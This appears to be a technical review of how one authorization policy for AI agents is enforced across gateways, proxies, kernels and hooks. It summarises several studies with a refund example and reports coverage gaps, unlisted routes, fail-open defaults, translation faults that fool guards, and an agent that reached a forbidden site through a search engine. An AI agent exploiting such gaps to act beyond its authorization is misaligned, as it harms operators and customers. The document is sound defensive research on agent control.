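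A shared language makes the rules easier to review, but it doesn't make them the same policy. The gateway's rule is about the amount of a refund, and the kernel's is about a network connection. Cedar's analyser treats these as unrelated actions with separate formulas, so it would report no conflict if the gateway refused a $3,000 refund while the kernel allowed the connection that could carry the refund.

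## Designs and proofs for applying one policy at several boundaries

Designers have two main ways to enforce one policy at several boundaries, such as a gateway and a kernel. They can use a shared decision point, where each boundary translates the action it intercepts into a common description and one engine checks that description against the policy. Or they can compile the policy into separate rules in each boundary's own terms, which each boundary then applies on its own.

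### One refund in two forms

Suppose the support agent can refund 300 dollars on order 7713 either by calling the refund tool or by sending a web request straight to the payment company:

```
Tool call:    process_refund    { "order": "7713", "amount": 300 }
Web request:  POST /v1/refunds  { "charge": "ch_88", "amount": 30000 }
```

A shared decision point should receive the same question in both cases, namely whether the agent may refund 300 dollars on order 7713. The gateway can copy the order and the amount from the tool call. The proxy's translator has to treat a POST to this address as a refund and read the company's amounts as cents. It also has to look up the order number for charge `ch_88`, because the request doesn't contain it and the engine cannot apply the 90-day rule without it.

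A wrong translation can be too lenient as well as too strict. If the company switches from cents to whole dollars and nobody updates the translator, it converts a refund of 3,000 dollars to 30 dollars, and the policy allows it.

An agent that operates a web browser adds another difficulty, because a click's coordinates don't show what the click will do. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension that checks the web requests caused by clicks instead of the clicks themselves. In an early experiment, the researchers forbade an agent to open a website directly, and it got there through a search engine. Their extension relies on an "agent sitemap", a list that identifies the action each of a website's requests performs. With such a list, a rule can cap a purchase at 50 dollars however the agent reaches the checkout. The extension added between 7.25 and 15 per cent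 to response times on a benchmark of prompt injection attacks. Meng and colleagues expect website developers to write and publish the lists. A payment company certainly knows best what its own requests mean, but the agent's operator then depends on it to keep the list correct.

A compiler needs the same facts as a translator, only earlier. From the 500-dollar limit it might produce these rules:

| Layer | Compiled rule | Refunds it allows |
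|---|---|---|
| Gateway | `amount < 500` on the refund tool | Under 500 dollars |
| Proxy | `amount < 50000` on `POST /v1/refunds` | Under 500 dollars |
| Kernel | Allow connections to the payment company | Any amount |
| Kernel, stricter version | Block these connections | None |

If the compiler attached the proxy's rule to the refund tool by mistake, the agent could refund 49,999 dollars.

### What a compiled rule has to preserve

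Zhou and Zhang state the condition that a correct compilation has to meet. Let *P* be the policy and *M*(*P*) the credentials and rules that implement it. Let *E*(*M*(*P*)) be the effects that these allow, and let α restate those effects in the policy's terms. If ⟦*P*⟧ is the set of effects that the policy allows, the condition is

α(*E*(*M*(*P*))) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧.

The proxy's rule admits requests with an amount below 50,000 cents. α divides the amount by 100, so these are refunds under 500 dollars, and the condition holds. It would also hold if the compiler failed to convert dollars to cents and wrote `amount < 500`. That rule would be safe but nearly useless, because it would allow only refunds under five dollars.

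The kernel rule that allows connections fails the condition because it lets a 3,000-dollar refund through, while the rule that blocks them meets the condition but prevents all refunds. A kernel rule is more useful in support of another check. It can stop the agent's own process from contacting the payment company and let only the proxy connect, so every refund has to go through the proxy.

According to Zhou and Zhang, a computer can check the condition if the policy and the descriptions of effects are in a decidable logic, α covers everything a call could touch, and no action can bypass the controls. Cedar meets the requirement for the policy, but the other requirements depend on software outside Cedar.

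Credentials can lose a restriction in the same way. In one of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user lets an agent send one particular summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but then issues a credential that permits sending mail in general. When the agent writes to Bob, the mail server finds the credential valid and delivers the message. Wei and Xiong observe that such restrictions disappear between components, even though each component does its own check properly. One of their theorems states that a chain of enforcement points loses no restriction if every translation preserves the labels that carry the restrictions. Most of the difficulty is in meeting that condition, and Wei and Xiong have not measured a deployed system.

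Tigera, which promotes using Cedar at both the gateway and the kernel, combines the two designs. It compiles Cedar rules into small BPF programs that the Linux kernel runs at chosen points. Tigera acknowledges in its post that only the "substrate-relevant subset" of the rules compiles and that the others stay at the gateway. A cap on refunds would presumably stay there. The post includes no test of whether the compiled rules keep their original meaning.

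### ClawLess: from permissions to system calls

In *ClawLess*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a more detailed design for compiling a policy down to the operating system. They assume that an agent will eventually turn malicious and can attack any defence. Each policy sets permissions on files, processes, network sockets (the endpoints of connections) and devices for three scopes: a sandbox for downloaded scripts, the agent itself, and the monitor that watches the agent.

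The permissions are Read, Write, Append, NoExecute and Visible. NoExecute is a restriction, because a more trusted component should run less outside code. Visible lets an agent refer to something without reading it, so the agent can, for example, use a password that never enters the model's context.

An SMT solver checks a configuration against general requirements, for example that the sandbox never has a permission the agent lacks and that downloaded scripts run only in the sandbox. If a developer lets the agent run a downloaded script directly, the solver reports a violation.

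A policy compiler then maps the permissions to system calls, the requests by which programs ask the operating system to do things. Part of the mapping looks like this:

| Permission | System calls on a file | System calls on a socket |
|---|---|---|
| Read | `read`, `mmap`, `sendfile` | `recvfrom`, `recvmsg` |
| Write | `write`, `mmap`, `sendfile` | `sendto`, `sendmsg` |
| NoExecute | `execve` | None |

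The name of a call doesn't always determine which permission it needs. `sendfile` copies data from a file to another file or to a socket, so it needs Read on the source and Write on the destination. The monitor has to inspect the arguments to identify both. `mmap`, which makes a file's contents appear in a program's memory, can need either permission, depending on its arguments. Even `read` identifies its file only by a number, which the monitor has to translate into a path before it can apply a rule about `/secure/*`.

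Like other checks in the operating system, a ClawLess policy can block writes to the payment company but cannot cap a refund.

Lu and colleagues describe their policies as formally verified. Their solver checks the abstract permissions, but they don't prove that the compiler's output enforces those permissions. If a call were missing from the mapping or listed under the wrong permission, the solver's result would not change. They also don't explain how a failed check stops a call, even though their programs attach to a tracepoint, a Linux hook that normally lets a program observe a call but not refuse it.

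The paper contains no evaluation, so it doesn't show how many attacks ClawLess stops or how much it slows an agent down. ClawLess's security also depends on the hardware and gVisor, the layer that separates the agent from the real kernel, having no vulnerabilities. Lu and colleagues admit that no software is free of vulnerabilities, but they defend the choice of gVisor by citing its one published vulnerability in ten years, against 37 for the more common Docker.

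### OpenAgentFlow: one event format for different agents

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAgentFlow*, take the other approach and send every action through one shared check. Their system covers several agents at once, including agents from different vendors, and converts each pending action into an event with nine fields:

| Field | Refund by tool call | Refund by click |
|---|---|---|
| Session | Maria's request | Maria's request |
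| Agent | Support agent | Browser agent |
| Channel | Tool | Screen |
| Action type | Tool call | Tap |
| Target | `process_refund` | "Refund" button |
| Payload | Order 7713, amount 300 | None |
| Origin of the data | Earlier tool results | Text on the screen |
| Other context | Agent's permitted tools | Contents of the screen |
| Time | 10:04 | 10:04 |

Both refunds have the same fields in this format but different contents, so a rule about `process_refund` doesn't match a tap on a button. The system has to work out from the screen that the tap is a refund, and for how much, before one rule can cover both.

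The shared check has four stages. The first applies explicit rules. The second looks for sensitive data and compares it with data from earlier in the session, so it can recognize a phone number from the contacts list in a later email. It ignores an agent's own account of where data came from. Language models handle the remaining cases, so not every decision follows from a rule.

Chen and colleagues report these results:

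| Test | Cases | Correct decisions | Unsafe actions stopped | Safe actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own suite | 300 | 94.00% | 95.35% | 7.81% |
| AgentDojo-Traj, a public benchmark | 1,220 | 97.62% | 96.59% | 1.96% |
| Android emulator | 98 | 90.82% | 82.50% | 3.45% |

On the public benchmark, the same language model without the earlier stages was right in only 91.48 per cent of cases and stopped 11.41 per cent of the safe actions, so sorting the actions first helped considerably. In the emulator, agents sometimes strayed from their scripted tasks, and accuracy rose to 92.86 per cent when Chen and colleagues accounted for what the agents had actually done.

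Most errors in the 300-case suite are normalization errors. The suite includes ten leaks of disguised data and ten harmless values, such as order numbers and room codes, that resemble sensitive ones. The rule-based stages missed all ten leaks and blocked all ten harmless values. The full system caught two of the leaks. In another test, the system compared email addresses incorrectly because it treated uppercase and lowercase letters as different.

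These suites compare each decision with a label. They don't test whether the same action gets the same decision through two channels, so they provide little evidence that one policy has the same effect everywhere. The system also doesn't check actions that bypass its instrumented channels.

### A register of routes

Zhu and Wang offer the most complete theory of how a shared policy can hold across interfaces. They start from sinks, the places where an action takes lasting effect. For refunds, the sink could be the ledger in which a payment becomes final. The operator works backwards from each sink to find every route to it, such as a button, a command, an API, a script or an MCP tool, and records the routes in a versioned inventory.

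Every registered route has to cross a check. The inventory comes with a graph of the components that an action passes through, in which some components are marked as checks. The requirement is that

for every registered route *r*, every path from the entry of *r* to its sink contains a check.

A computer can verify this by deleting the checks from the graph. If a path still leads from an entry to its sink, that path bypasses the checks.

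Each route also has a normalizer, the program that translates its actions. The normalizer has to fill in ten fields, which Zhu and Wang call the canonical effect. For the refund they could be:

```
{ "principal": "support-assistant",  "operation": "refund",
  "resource": "order-7713",          "recipient": "maria",
  "fields": { "currency": "USD" },   "quantity": 300,
  "purpose": "customer-support",     "dataClass": "none",
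  "stateKey": "order-7713",          "sinkId": "refund-ledger" }
```

Every field must be present, even if it is empty. If the payment company defaults to refunding the full price when a request contains no amount, the normalizer has to write out that price so that the policy applies to the refund that will actually happen.

### A ticket for one route and a second check

An allowed action doesn't go ahead immediately. It passes through three steps:

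1. **Prepare.** The system normalizes the action, applies the policy and reads the current state of the order. It then issues a ticket that records the agent, the route, the effect, the version of the inventory, the state of the order and the history of earlier effects.
2. **Commit.** A component next to the sink normalizes the action again, compares everything with the ticket and applies the policy once more. If all of it still matches, the component uses up the ticket and carries out the action in one indivisible step.
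3. **Receipt.** The sink returns a record of what changed. The system reports success only if this record matches the ticket.

If a clerk refunds order 7713 after the agent has prepared its own refund, the order's state no longer matches the ticket and the system denies the agent's refund. The system also denies it if the agent's permission has expired in the meantime.

The ticket is valid for only one route. If the agent prepares the refund with the button and then tries to use the ticket on the command line, the system cancels the ticket, and the agent has to prepare the refund again through the command line. The system does this because the command might have different defaults, even though the policy would allow the refund either way.

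A reply can also get lost after the money has been sent. The system then reports the outcome as indeterminate, because a denial could lead the agent to try again. All tickets for one request share a key, and the sink accepts each key only once, even if the agent switches interfaces.

This protection depends on the agent reusing the request's identifier. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may replan after a timeout and change the arguments, split the request or pick another tool. A retry with a new identifier gets a new key, so the system could pay Maria twice if the policy still allows the second refund.

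In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a design for financial transfers that also checks an agent's permission again when the agent uses it. A positive decision leads to a separate single-use grant, which the system validates when the agent redeems it. They tested a small program that keeps its grants in memory. In each of 100 trials, they made 32 simultaneous attempts to redeem one grant, and exactly one succeeded. They state that their design does not ensure that every transfer goes through the check.

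### The theorems and their premises

Zhu and Wang prove six theorems, which rest on nine premises. They also describe what can go wrong if a premise fails:

| Premise | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| 1. The inventory and graph match the deployed system exactly | An unlisted software library reaches the sink unchecked |
| 2. The program that verifies the graph is correct | It accepts a graph with a path around the check |
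| 3. Each normalizer reports the action's real effect | A normalizer drops the recipient, and an external message looks internal |
| 4. Identity, permissions, state and time come from authoritative sources | An outdated cache hides that a name now refers to something else |
| 5. Labels on data survive a change of interface | An agent reads a secret on screen and sends it through MCP without its label |
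| 6. The policy ignores which interface an action uses | The same action is allowed by button and denied by API |
| 7. The final check and the action are one indivisible step | Two processes use the same ticket at the same moment |
| 8. Receipts match what happened | A genuine receipt for another action passes for this one |
| 9. Nobody can forge or swap identifiers | An attacker changes a ticket's route and keeps its identifier |

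The theorems are:

| Theorem | Guarantee | Premises |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Refinement | Every effect at a sink came through one registered route and is the change that the route declares | 1–4, 7–9 |
| 2. Same decision | Actions with the same effect get the same decision in the same state, but each route needs its own ticket | 3, 4, 6, 7, 9 |
| 3. No laundering | A forbidden effect stays forbidden when an agent switches or combines interfaces | All |
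| 4. Current state | An action commits only if the recorded state is still current and the permission has not expired | 4, 7, 9 |
| 5. Outcomes | Every reported success has a matching receipt, and each request takes effect at most once | 7–9 |
| 6. Confinement | All effects of a run, taken in order, form a sequence that the policy accepts | All |

The first theorem also requires that the graph has passed verification. The third covers only the combinations that the operator has declared count as a new effect, such as reading a confidential file and then sending its contents to an outsider.

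The proofs are fairly short because the premises do so much of the work. For the theorem about equal decisions, let *N*₁ and *N*₂ be the normalizers for the tool call *x*₁ and the web request *x*₂. If both produce the same effect *e*, and the policy looks only at *e* and the current state θ, then

Auth(θ, *N*₁(*x*₁)) = Auth(θ, *e*) = Auth(θ, *N*₂(*x*₂)).

The confinement theorem follows by induction. A run with no effects is acceptable, and the policy must allow each new effect given the full history, so the extended run is acceptable too.

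If the proxy's normalizer mistakes cents for dollars and reports 30,000 dollars, the two effects differ, so the theorem about equal decisions doesn't apply and the proof cannot reveal the mistake. Unlike Cedar's Lean proofs, these proofs are written for human readers, and no computer has checked them.

### Tests of the reference version

Zhu and Wang built a reference version with 12 kinds of effect, such as deleting a document, sending a message or recording a ledger entry. An agent can produce each of them through five interfaces, which makes 60 routes. They ran 1,732 scenarios in two versions of the software that differ in how they pass messages, for a total of 3,464 runs:

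| Scenario | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted action | 960 | All committed |
| Forbidden action | 960 | All denied |
| Forbidden action through another interface | 768 | All denied |
| Ticket moved to another route | 192 | All committed, but only with a new ticket |
| State changed before commit | 192 | All denied |
| Unregistered interface | 192 | All denied |
| Confidential read, then a message to an outsider | 200 | Read allowed, message denied |

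Zhu and Wang also calculated how simpler designs would do on the 1,732 scenarios. A check at one interface alone would classify 576 correctly. A shared policy over normalized actions would classify 1,440 correctly but miss the moved tickets, the changed states and the combinations, which the ticket and the second check can catch. These proportions mean little, though, because Zhu and Wang chose how many scenarios of each kind to include.

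They then introduced deliberate faults, known as mutants, to see whether the system would reject them:

- **Inventory and graph:** 24 mutants, for example with a missing route or a path around the check.
- **Normalizers:** 720 mutants, twelve for each route. Ten of the twelve leave out one of the required fields, and the other two give the wrong entry point or the wrong type of action.
- **Records of runs:** 26 mutants with false or missing entries, which a separate checking program had to find.

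The system rejected all of them. It also behaved as specified in all 168 further tests of the commit step, which included faults such as expired permissions, reused tickets and lost receipts.

The normalizer tests show that the system detects a missing amount, but not that it would detect a wrong one. The reference normalizers receive actions already divided into fields, and they don't have to interpret a typed command or convert cents into dollars. The permissions in the tests also fix every field exactly, so a refund reported as 30,000 instead of 300 would not match its permission. But a rule such as "under 500" would allow a refund of 3,000 dollars if a faulty normalizer reported it as 30.

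To see whether the design could fit existing software, Zhu and Wang adapted it to the message formats of WeaveBench and Magentic-UI, two public projects for computer-use agents. The system accepted all 48 valid calls and rejected all 15 invalid ones. Zhu and Wang did not run either project, and the calls needed an extra record that neither project produces. The researchers' code and data are private, so nobody else can repeat the tests.

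### A route that nobody listed

The proof covers only the routes that the operator has found and registered. Suppose a developer left an old refund script on a server, with working credentials, and the script is not in the inventory. The verification would still succeed, because every registered route crosses a check, but the agent could pay out any amount through the script, violating Anderson's requirement that the mechanism run every time.

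The reference tests can't show how likely this is, because Zhu and Wang didn't use a real system, where a route could be overlooked. They generated the graph from a template in which all 60 routes pass through the same shared check. They also acknowledge that their method can't interpret arbitrary shell commands, so operators should either give an agent a limited set of well-defined commands or leave the shell outside the guarantee. Leaving it out would exclude much of the work that coding agents do.

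Zhu and Wang reply that people can check a finite claim about a particular version. A reviewer can refute the claim that an inventory of 60 routes is complete by finding a sixty-first. The operator then registers that route in a new version, and tickets from the old version stop working. The old version's guarantee does not expand to cover the new route. This is a fair defence, since a vendor's general assurance that an agent "cannot bypass" its product gives a reviewer no such list to examine. But the theorems don't help anyone find the missing route in the first place.

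To find unlisted routes, Zhu and Wang recommend gathering evidence both where requests enter and where actions take effect. Software builds and network settings can reveal entry points, and receipts at the sink show which actions took effect. The company could compare the payment company's records with its own tickets every day. A refund without a ticket would point to an unlisted route, but the company would discover it only after the money had been paid out.

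The normalizers need a different kind of evidence. The company could send the same refund through each route to a test account and compare the ledger's records with each normalizer's output. It would have to repeat the comparison whenever a tool changes. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a tool that begins to forward data to an outside service while its name and arguments stay the same. The inventory would look the same, but the old description of the tool's effects would be false.

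## Measurements of coverage and agreement across boundaries

If an operator overlooked a route or a normalizer misread an amount, the refund limit would fail even though Zhu and Wang's proofs would still be valid. Two studies from November 2026 looked for such faults in running software. Toyoda and colleagues measured which of an agent's actions reach a check, and Shaw tested whether the checks at four boundaries of one system agree.

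### Fifteen action paths and eight placements

Toyoda and colleagues list 15 paths by which an agent's action can take effect, including remote tool servers, tool servers on the same machine, programs that the agent starts, network connections and other agents. For eight placements of a control, they worked out whether the control checks the action on each path, a mechanism outside the policy prevents it, or it goes ahead unchecked. On some paths, the outcome depends on how the operator sets up the system.

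| Placement of the control | Checked | Prevented | Depends on set-up | Unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway for remote tool servers | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| The same, with direct network connections blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| The same, with local tool servers also behind the gateway | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Harness's own permission checks | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Harness's checks plus a gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
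| Policy engine in the agent's process | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The only path a kernel control definitely misses is a tool that works entirely in the agent's own memory and so affects nothing outside it.

Adding a gateway to the harness's checks leaves the number of checked paths at five, because the harness already checks every call that the gateway would receive. The gateway does add information, since it can read the message actually sent to the tool server. Combining all the placements above the kernel would check five paths, prevent one, and leave four dependent on the set-up. The remaining five would go unchecked however many such controls the operator installed. The table may slightly understate the coverage of the harness and gateway together, because it counts two paths as unchecked that it lists as dependent on the set-up for a gateway alone.

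An operator cares more about the share of actions that reach a check than about the number of paths checked. If an agent works almost entirely through remote tool servers, a gateway that checks one path in 15 may still cover nearly everything it does. Toyoda and colleagues did not measure how often agents use each path. They also drew up their list of paths themselves, in discussion with two language models. Another team might have divided the paths differently or found more.

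### What the kernel sensor recorded

The counts in the table are deductions, which Toyoda and colleagues tested by running a fixed workload of 15 actions under each placement. These actions cover only four of the 15 paths, so the results for the other 11 are still deductions. The harness replayed the same actions every time without a language model, so any difference between runs came from the controls.

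A sensor in the host's kernel recorded what happened, and guardscope compared this record with the control's log. If the log showed a denial, for example, the kernel's record had to contain no trace of the action. Each run began with an action the policy forbids, and the measurement started only after the control had refused it. Without this step, a control still starting up would have looked like one that misses everything.

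For the placements above the kernel, the runs matched the deductions. With the harness's checks and a gateway in place, all seven tool calls in the workload reached a check. The other eight actions, which included writing files and opening network connections, took effect unchecked. When the operator's settings blocked direct connections, the kernel's record confirmed that both attempts failed. A second, independently built harness produced the same counts with a plain gateway.

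The kernel control that Toyoda and colleagues tested, ActPlane, did less well. This research system compiles rules into programs attached to hooks in the Linux kernel. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) promise in *ActPlane* that it checks every event delivered to a configured hook. The table puts all four tested paths within a kernel control's reach, but ActPlane checked only seven of the 15 actions, allowing six and stopping one. It missed all seven tool calls and one network action. Toyoda and colleagues therefore treat 13 paths as an upper limit, which a product reaches only if it has hooks everywhere they are needed. ActPlane also loaded on only one of the three kernel versions they tried.

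The two sets of controls missed almost entirely different actions. ActPlane checked seven of the eight actions that the harness and gateway had missed, so running both sets on one machine should have checked 14 of the 15. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining harness checks with kernel monitoring, but they did not run the two together.

### What a check can read

A kernel control has greater reach but captures less detail, as the refund example showed. It also records programs that have nothing to do with the agent. According to Toyoda and colleagues, a policy engine in the agent's process reads the values in a tool call but not the tool's name or the session. The harness's own permission checks can use all three.

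Zheng and colleagues offer some evidence on how much this detail matters. They studied the instruction files that 64 popular software projects provide for coding agents, and found 1,361 statements that require, forbid or restrict something an agent does. They then sorted these by what a control would need in order to enforce them:

| What a control needs | Share of the 1,361 rules |
|---|---|
| One command, file access or connection | 29% |
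| Several such events in combination | 16% |
| Contents of files | 38% |
| The agent's reasoning or style of communication | 17% |

ActPlane can address the first two groups, which make up about 45 per cent of the rules. Even for those, someone usually has to supply more information. For example, a kernel cannot enforce "Run the full test suite before committing" until someone names the command that runs the tests. Only 26 per cent of all the rules outside the last group included everything a control would need. All the projects are software projects, so the shares may be quite different for an agent that handles refunds.

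### The single checkpoint and its conditions

AWS promises "a single checkpoint the LLM can't circumvent", but only for tool traffic routed through its gateway. Toyoda and colleagues report that a plain gateway checks one path in 15. The promise therefore gives no assurance about an agent that can also start programs or open its own connections.

The best reply is that an action that cannot happen does not need to be checked. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues, 2026) adds two conditions to keeping credentials away from the agent. The gateway must supply the credentials after it approves a call, and every tool and outgoing connection must go through the gateway. A refund script in the agent's environment would then have no connection to the payment company and no password for it.

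*Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor built on this idea at the edge of an isolated environment. The isolation layer offers no other channel, so the monitor's coverage doesn't depend on which interface the agent uses. Many of the unchecked paths also matter less, because writing a file inside a disposable environment, for example, doesn't send a payment to anyone.

Blocking can also make a developer's mistake cause an outage instead of an unauthorized action. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) calls complete mediation "an assumption, not a guarantee", because a developer can forget to put the check around one tool. If nothing else blocks that tool, it acts unchecked and nobody notices. If the kernel refuses connections from unapproved programs, the tool stops working and someone investigates. Network rules do this only for effects that travel over the network, so other effects need their own rules.

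I would not read guardscope's low figure for gateways as refuting AWS, since its gateway designs block at most one path and don't include full isolation. But the reply shifts much of the burden of proof from the policy to the deployment. Whether a deployment has a single checkpoint depends on its network rules, credentials and isolation layer. Cedar's analyser examines none of these, so someone has to test them after every change. The third-party guide *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit* reports that the documentation for the gateway product Toyoda and colleagues tested gives similar advice, recommending that agents run in separate containers.

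Measurements of isolation itself are scarce. Ali and colleagues only simulated theirs, with a step that creates no real barrier. What they did measure is how much a check achieves when an action reaches it. They generated 2,000 synthetic requests, 1,093 of them attacks, and added layers of control one at a time:

| Controls in place | Attacks stopped, of 1,093 |
|---|---|
| Permissions by role | 737 |
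| Plus a rule that users stay within their own organization's data | 790 |
| Plus rules on delegated requests and a risk score | 815 |
| Plus verification of signed credentials | 823 |

The third layer also rejected 26 of 555 legitimate requests. The remaining 270 attacks succeeded under every combination because each used a permitted tool and permitted data. The researchers designed both the attacks and the rules, so the percentages would differ elsewhere.

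Ali and colleagues replayed the attackers' tool calls from AgentDojo, a public prompt injection benchmark, through a gateway. The gateway stopped 523 of 588 harmful goals and left the calls for 91 of 97 ordinary tasks untouched. Some of the attacks it missed sent harmful content to a legitimate recipient. Complete coverage would not have stopped these attacks, because the gateway checked the calls and allowed them.

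### One decision point behind four boundaries

Shaw assumes coverage and tests whether the same action gets the same decision at different boundaries. The system under test, Oathpost, is Shaw's own. Its wrapper, MCP gateway, network proxy and coding-agent hook all send authorization requests to one decision point.

Let *E*ₘ be the set of test cases that boundary *m* can present to the decision point without changing what they ask. Let outₘ(*c*) be the outcome of case *c* at that boundary. The outcome includes the decision, the result of every rule and any changes that the policy makes to the arguments. Shaw's first property compares the gateway, the proxy and the hook with the wrapper:

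for every case *c* in *E*ₘ, outₘ(*c*) = out_wrapper(*c*).

The second property requires every call to leave exactly one decision record, which shows the boundary's request and the decision point's response. The boundary must also enforce that response, so the tool runs only if the decision point allowed the call.

A component's own report would be weak evidence of coverage or agreement, so Shaw recorded the traffic between each boundary and the decision point. Shaw also placed a dummy tool behind each boundary to show whether the call got through. Shaw used 180 cases from Oathpost's test suite and 1,360 that a program generated from unusual numbers, text and addresses.

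In each full run, the three boundaries produced 1,865 outcomes that Shaw could compare with the wrapper's, and all of them matched. Three runs gave identical results. Shaw also sent all 1,540 cases with only the name of the boundary changed, and no decision changed. So in Oathpost, the policy's decisions do not depend on which interface an action uses, a property that Zhu and Wang have to assume in their proofs.

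Agreement is easier to achieve with one decision point than with rules compiled separately for the gateway and the kernel. The compiler could also make those rules disagree, and Shaw's results provide no evidence about whether it does.

### Five cases without a decision

The exception involved five generated cases at the hook. The hook checks the size of the input before it queries the decision point. This check was based on the assumption that the decision point would reject certain inputs, but the decision point accepts them. In the five cases, the hook stopped at its own check and sent no query. The other three boundaries queried the decision point, which denied all five calls.

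What happened next depended on the fail mode:

| Setting | What the hook did | What it recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-closed | Refused the call | A refusal, but no decision |
| Fail-open | Gave no verdict | One more call on a counter of missing decisions |

Failing closed is safe in these cases, but it would also block a permitted call with the same kind of input and give the user a misleading reason. Under the fail-open setting, Oathpost does not stop the call, and the coding agent's own permission settings determine whether it runs. Shaw tested the hook without a real coding agent, so the study doesn't show how often such calls would run.

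By default, Oathpost fails open with an alert, even for roles whose policy it is supposed to enforce. If an operator turns on enforcement without also changing this setting, Oathpost still allows actions when it can't check them. Shaw advises operators to set every enforced role to fail closed.

Coding agents can have similar defaults. In a 2025 version of its Claude Code documentation, Anthropic says that a hook blocks an action by returning one particular error code, and that execution continues after any other error. According to the unofficial guide claude.nagdy.me, a newer setting lets operators block the action when a hook fails, but by default most actions still proceed.

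The 180 original cases did not contain this kind of input. Shaw found the defect only because the generated cases included it and because the test compared the hook with boundaries built on different assumptions.

### Cases that a boundary cannot carry

The 1,865 equal outcomes exclude every case that a boundary could not present. Shaw calls these cases "not expressible" and records a reason for each. Sometimes the boundary lacks the information, as with an ordinary web request, which has no field for the chain of people and agents on whose behalf it acts. In other cases the limit is the adapter, the test code that feeds cases to the boundary, and a better adapter could have presented them.

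| Boundary | Compared, all equal | Limit of the boundary | Limit of the adapter only | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP gateway | 345 | 317 | 878 | 0 |
| Network proxy | 1,173 | 367 | 0 | 0 |
| Coding-agent hook | 347 | 331 | 857 | 5 |

The gateway and the hook each handled fewer than a quarter of the 1,540 cases. With ideal adapters, the gateway could have received up to 1,223 and the hook up to 1,209, slightly more than the proxy. The proxy's lead therefore reflects the design of the tests more than an advantage of proxies. Shaw distinguished the limits of the tests from those of the boundaries by reading the source code, and has not tested the missing cases.

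The wrapper's apparently complete coverage is also partly an effect of the test, because the test adapter sends requests straight to the decision point and can include any field. The real wrapper supplies no network destination, so an operator could not rely on it to enforce the destination rules it seems to pass.

The results by type of rule are more informative than the totals. The gateway and the proxy carried all 266 cases about limits on arguments, such as a cap on refunds. The hook carried 261, and the five failures were the rest. Of the 859 cases about destinations, the gateway and the hook carried three each and the proxy carried 831. More than half of all the cases concerned destinations, which is much of the reason the overall figures are low.

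### A destination rule with no destination to judge

Suppose the company allows its agent to send data only to the payment company. The proxy can apply this rule because it has the destination of each request. A gateway may have only the name of the tool the agent is calling, such as `send_report`. Unless someone has configured the gateway with the address that tool uses, its authorization request to the decision point contains no destination.

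In Oathpost, the decision point then reports the rule as "not applicable" and allows the call if no other rule fails, even when that rule lists the only permitted destinations. This is a design choice, since two cases in the test suite check for it. The wrapper, the gateway and the hook all produce the same result, so comparing them doesn't alert the operator. An operator who reads the decision record can see that the rule did not apply.

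A Cedar `forbid` rule about destinations has the same gap if its `has` test is misplaced, as in the 90-day rule. With the test in the right place, the gateway would refuse every call to `send_report` until someone supplied the address. That is inconvenient, but the operator would notice the missing address on the first day.

Shaw suggests a check before deployment that lists the boundaries where each rule can take effect. A schema for each boundary would be one way to start, because it would show which rules need information that that boundary never provides.

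### Comparing the questions as well as the answers

To find out how good the tests are, Shaw introduced faults into the traffic at each boundary. The tests flagged all 2,660 combinations of case and fault in which the fault could make a difference. These faults came from the suite's own catalogue, so the result mainly confirms that the suite works as designed.

In 217 test cases, the boundary removed the arguments before querying the decision point. In 97 of these, the outcome did not change, so the tests caught the loss only by comparing against the original request.

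A refund request may include a shipping charge that no current rule uses. If the proxy drops the charge, every decision is still correct, so tests that compare decisions will pass. If someone later adds a rule that limits the total of the refund and the shipping charge, the policy will be correct and the old tests will still pass, but the proxy won't send the charge that the rule needs. Comparing the recorded requests would have revealed the fault before anyone wrote the rule.

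Dropped destinations were even harder to detect by comparing outcomes, which revealed 46 of the 131 cases at the proxy. Comparing requests revealed all 131.

Shaw also made 149 small changes to the source code of the three boundaries. The tests detected 76, eight of them only through the recorded evidence. Some of the 73 undetected changes don't affect behaviour, but others point to gaps in the tests. For example, the original test suite would still pass if a boundary omitted the field that records on whose authority a call is made.

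### The same action in a different form

Other researchers have found translation problems outside Oathpost. In *ToolRosetta*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested guards, which here are language models that judge whether an agent's next action is safe. They rewrote each action from a structured tool call into an equivalent shell command, changing nothing else. A program converted each command back to confirm that the tool and arguments were the same.

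Four of five specialized guards then blocked harmless actions on AgentDojo more often, by 21 to 47 percentage points. One guard's false-alarm rate rose from about 8 to 29 per cent. The fifth guard hardly changed, and no error rate for the leading general-purpose models moved by more than 3.4 points. Putting a short parser in front of the guard to restore the original tool call, a small-scale form of normalization, removes the effect for these commands. The researchers caution that the parser would not handle arbitrary code.

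Information can also change on the way back from a tool. Patodiya (2026), in *Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks*, gave four agent frameworks the same tool results and examined what each passed on. The study found 13 cases in which a framework changed or lost a distinction that the test required, such as a separate field for structured data. Google's framework was the only one that met all the main requirements. Some values survived as text, and whether a loss matters depends on the program that reads the result. The study did not examine authorization decisions, but a later authorization check may need a tool's result, such as an order date that a rule depends on.

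### What two engines catch

Oathpost's decision point evaluates every live request twice, once with an engine written in Python and once with Rego in Open Policy Agent. If the two engines disagree about which rules fail, the decision point returns no decision. Cedar's developers instead compare their engine with a model before release.

Shaw made 350 small changes to the engines and the code they share, of which 343 produced a result:

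| Effect of the change | Number |
|---|---|
| The engines disagreed on at least one case | 228 |
| An engine failed with an error | 9 |
| The policy would no longer compile | 8 |
| Only a change to the arguments differed | 7 |
| Both engines agreed on a wrong result | 5 |
| No test noticed | 86 |

Comparing the two engines exposed two thirds of the faults. It cannot expose a fault in shared code that leads both engines to the same wrong answer. For example, both use the same Python code to interpret network addresses, so a mistake there could go unnoticed. In the five cases where both engines agreed on a wrong result, only an expected answer written by a person revealed the problem. Some of the 86 unnoticed changes may not affect behaviour, so 86 is an upper limit on the number of missed faults.

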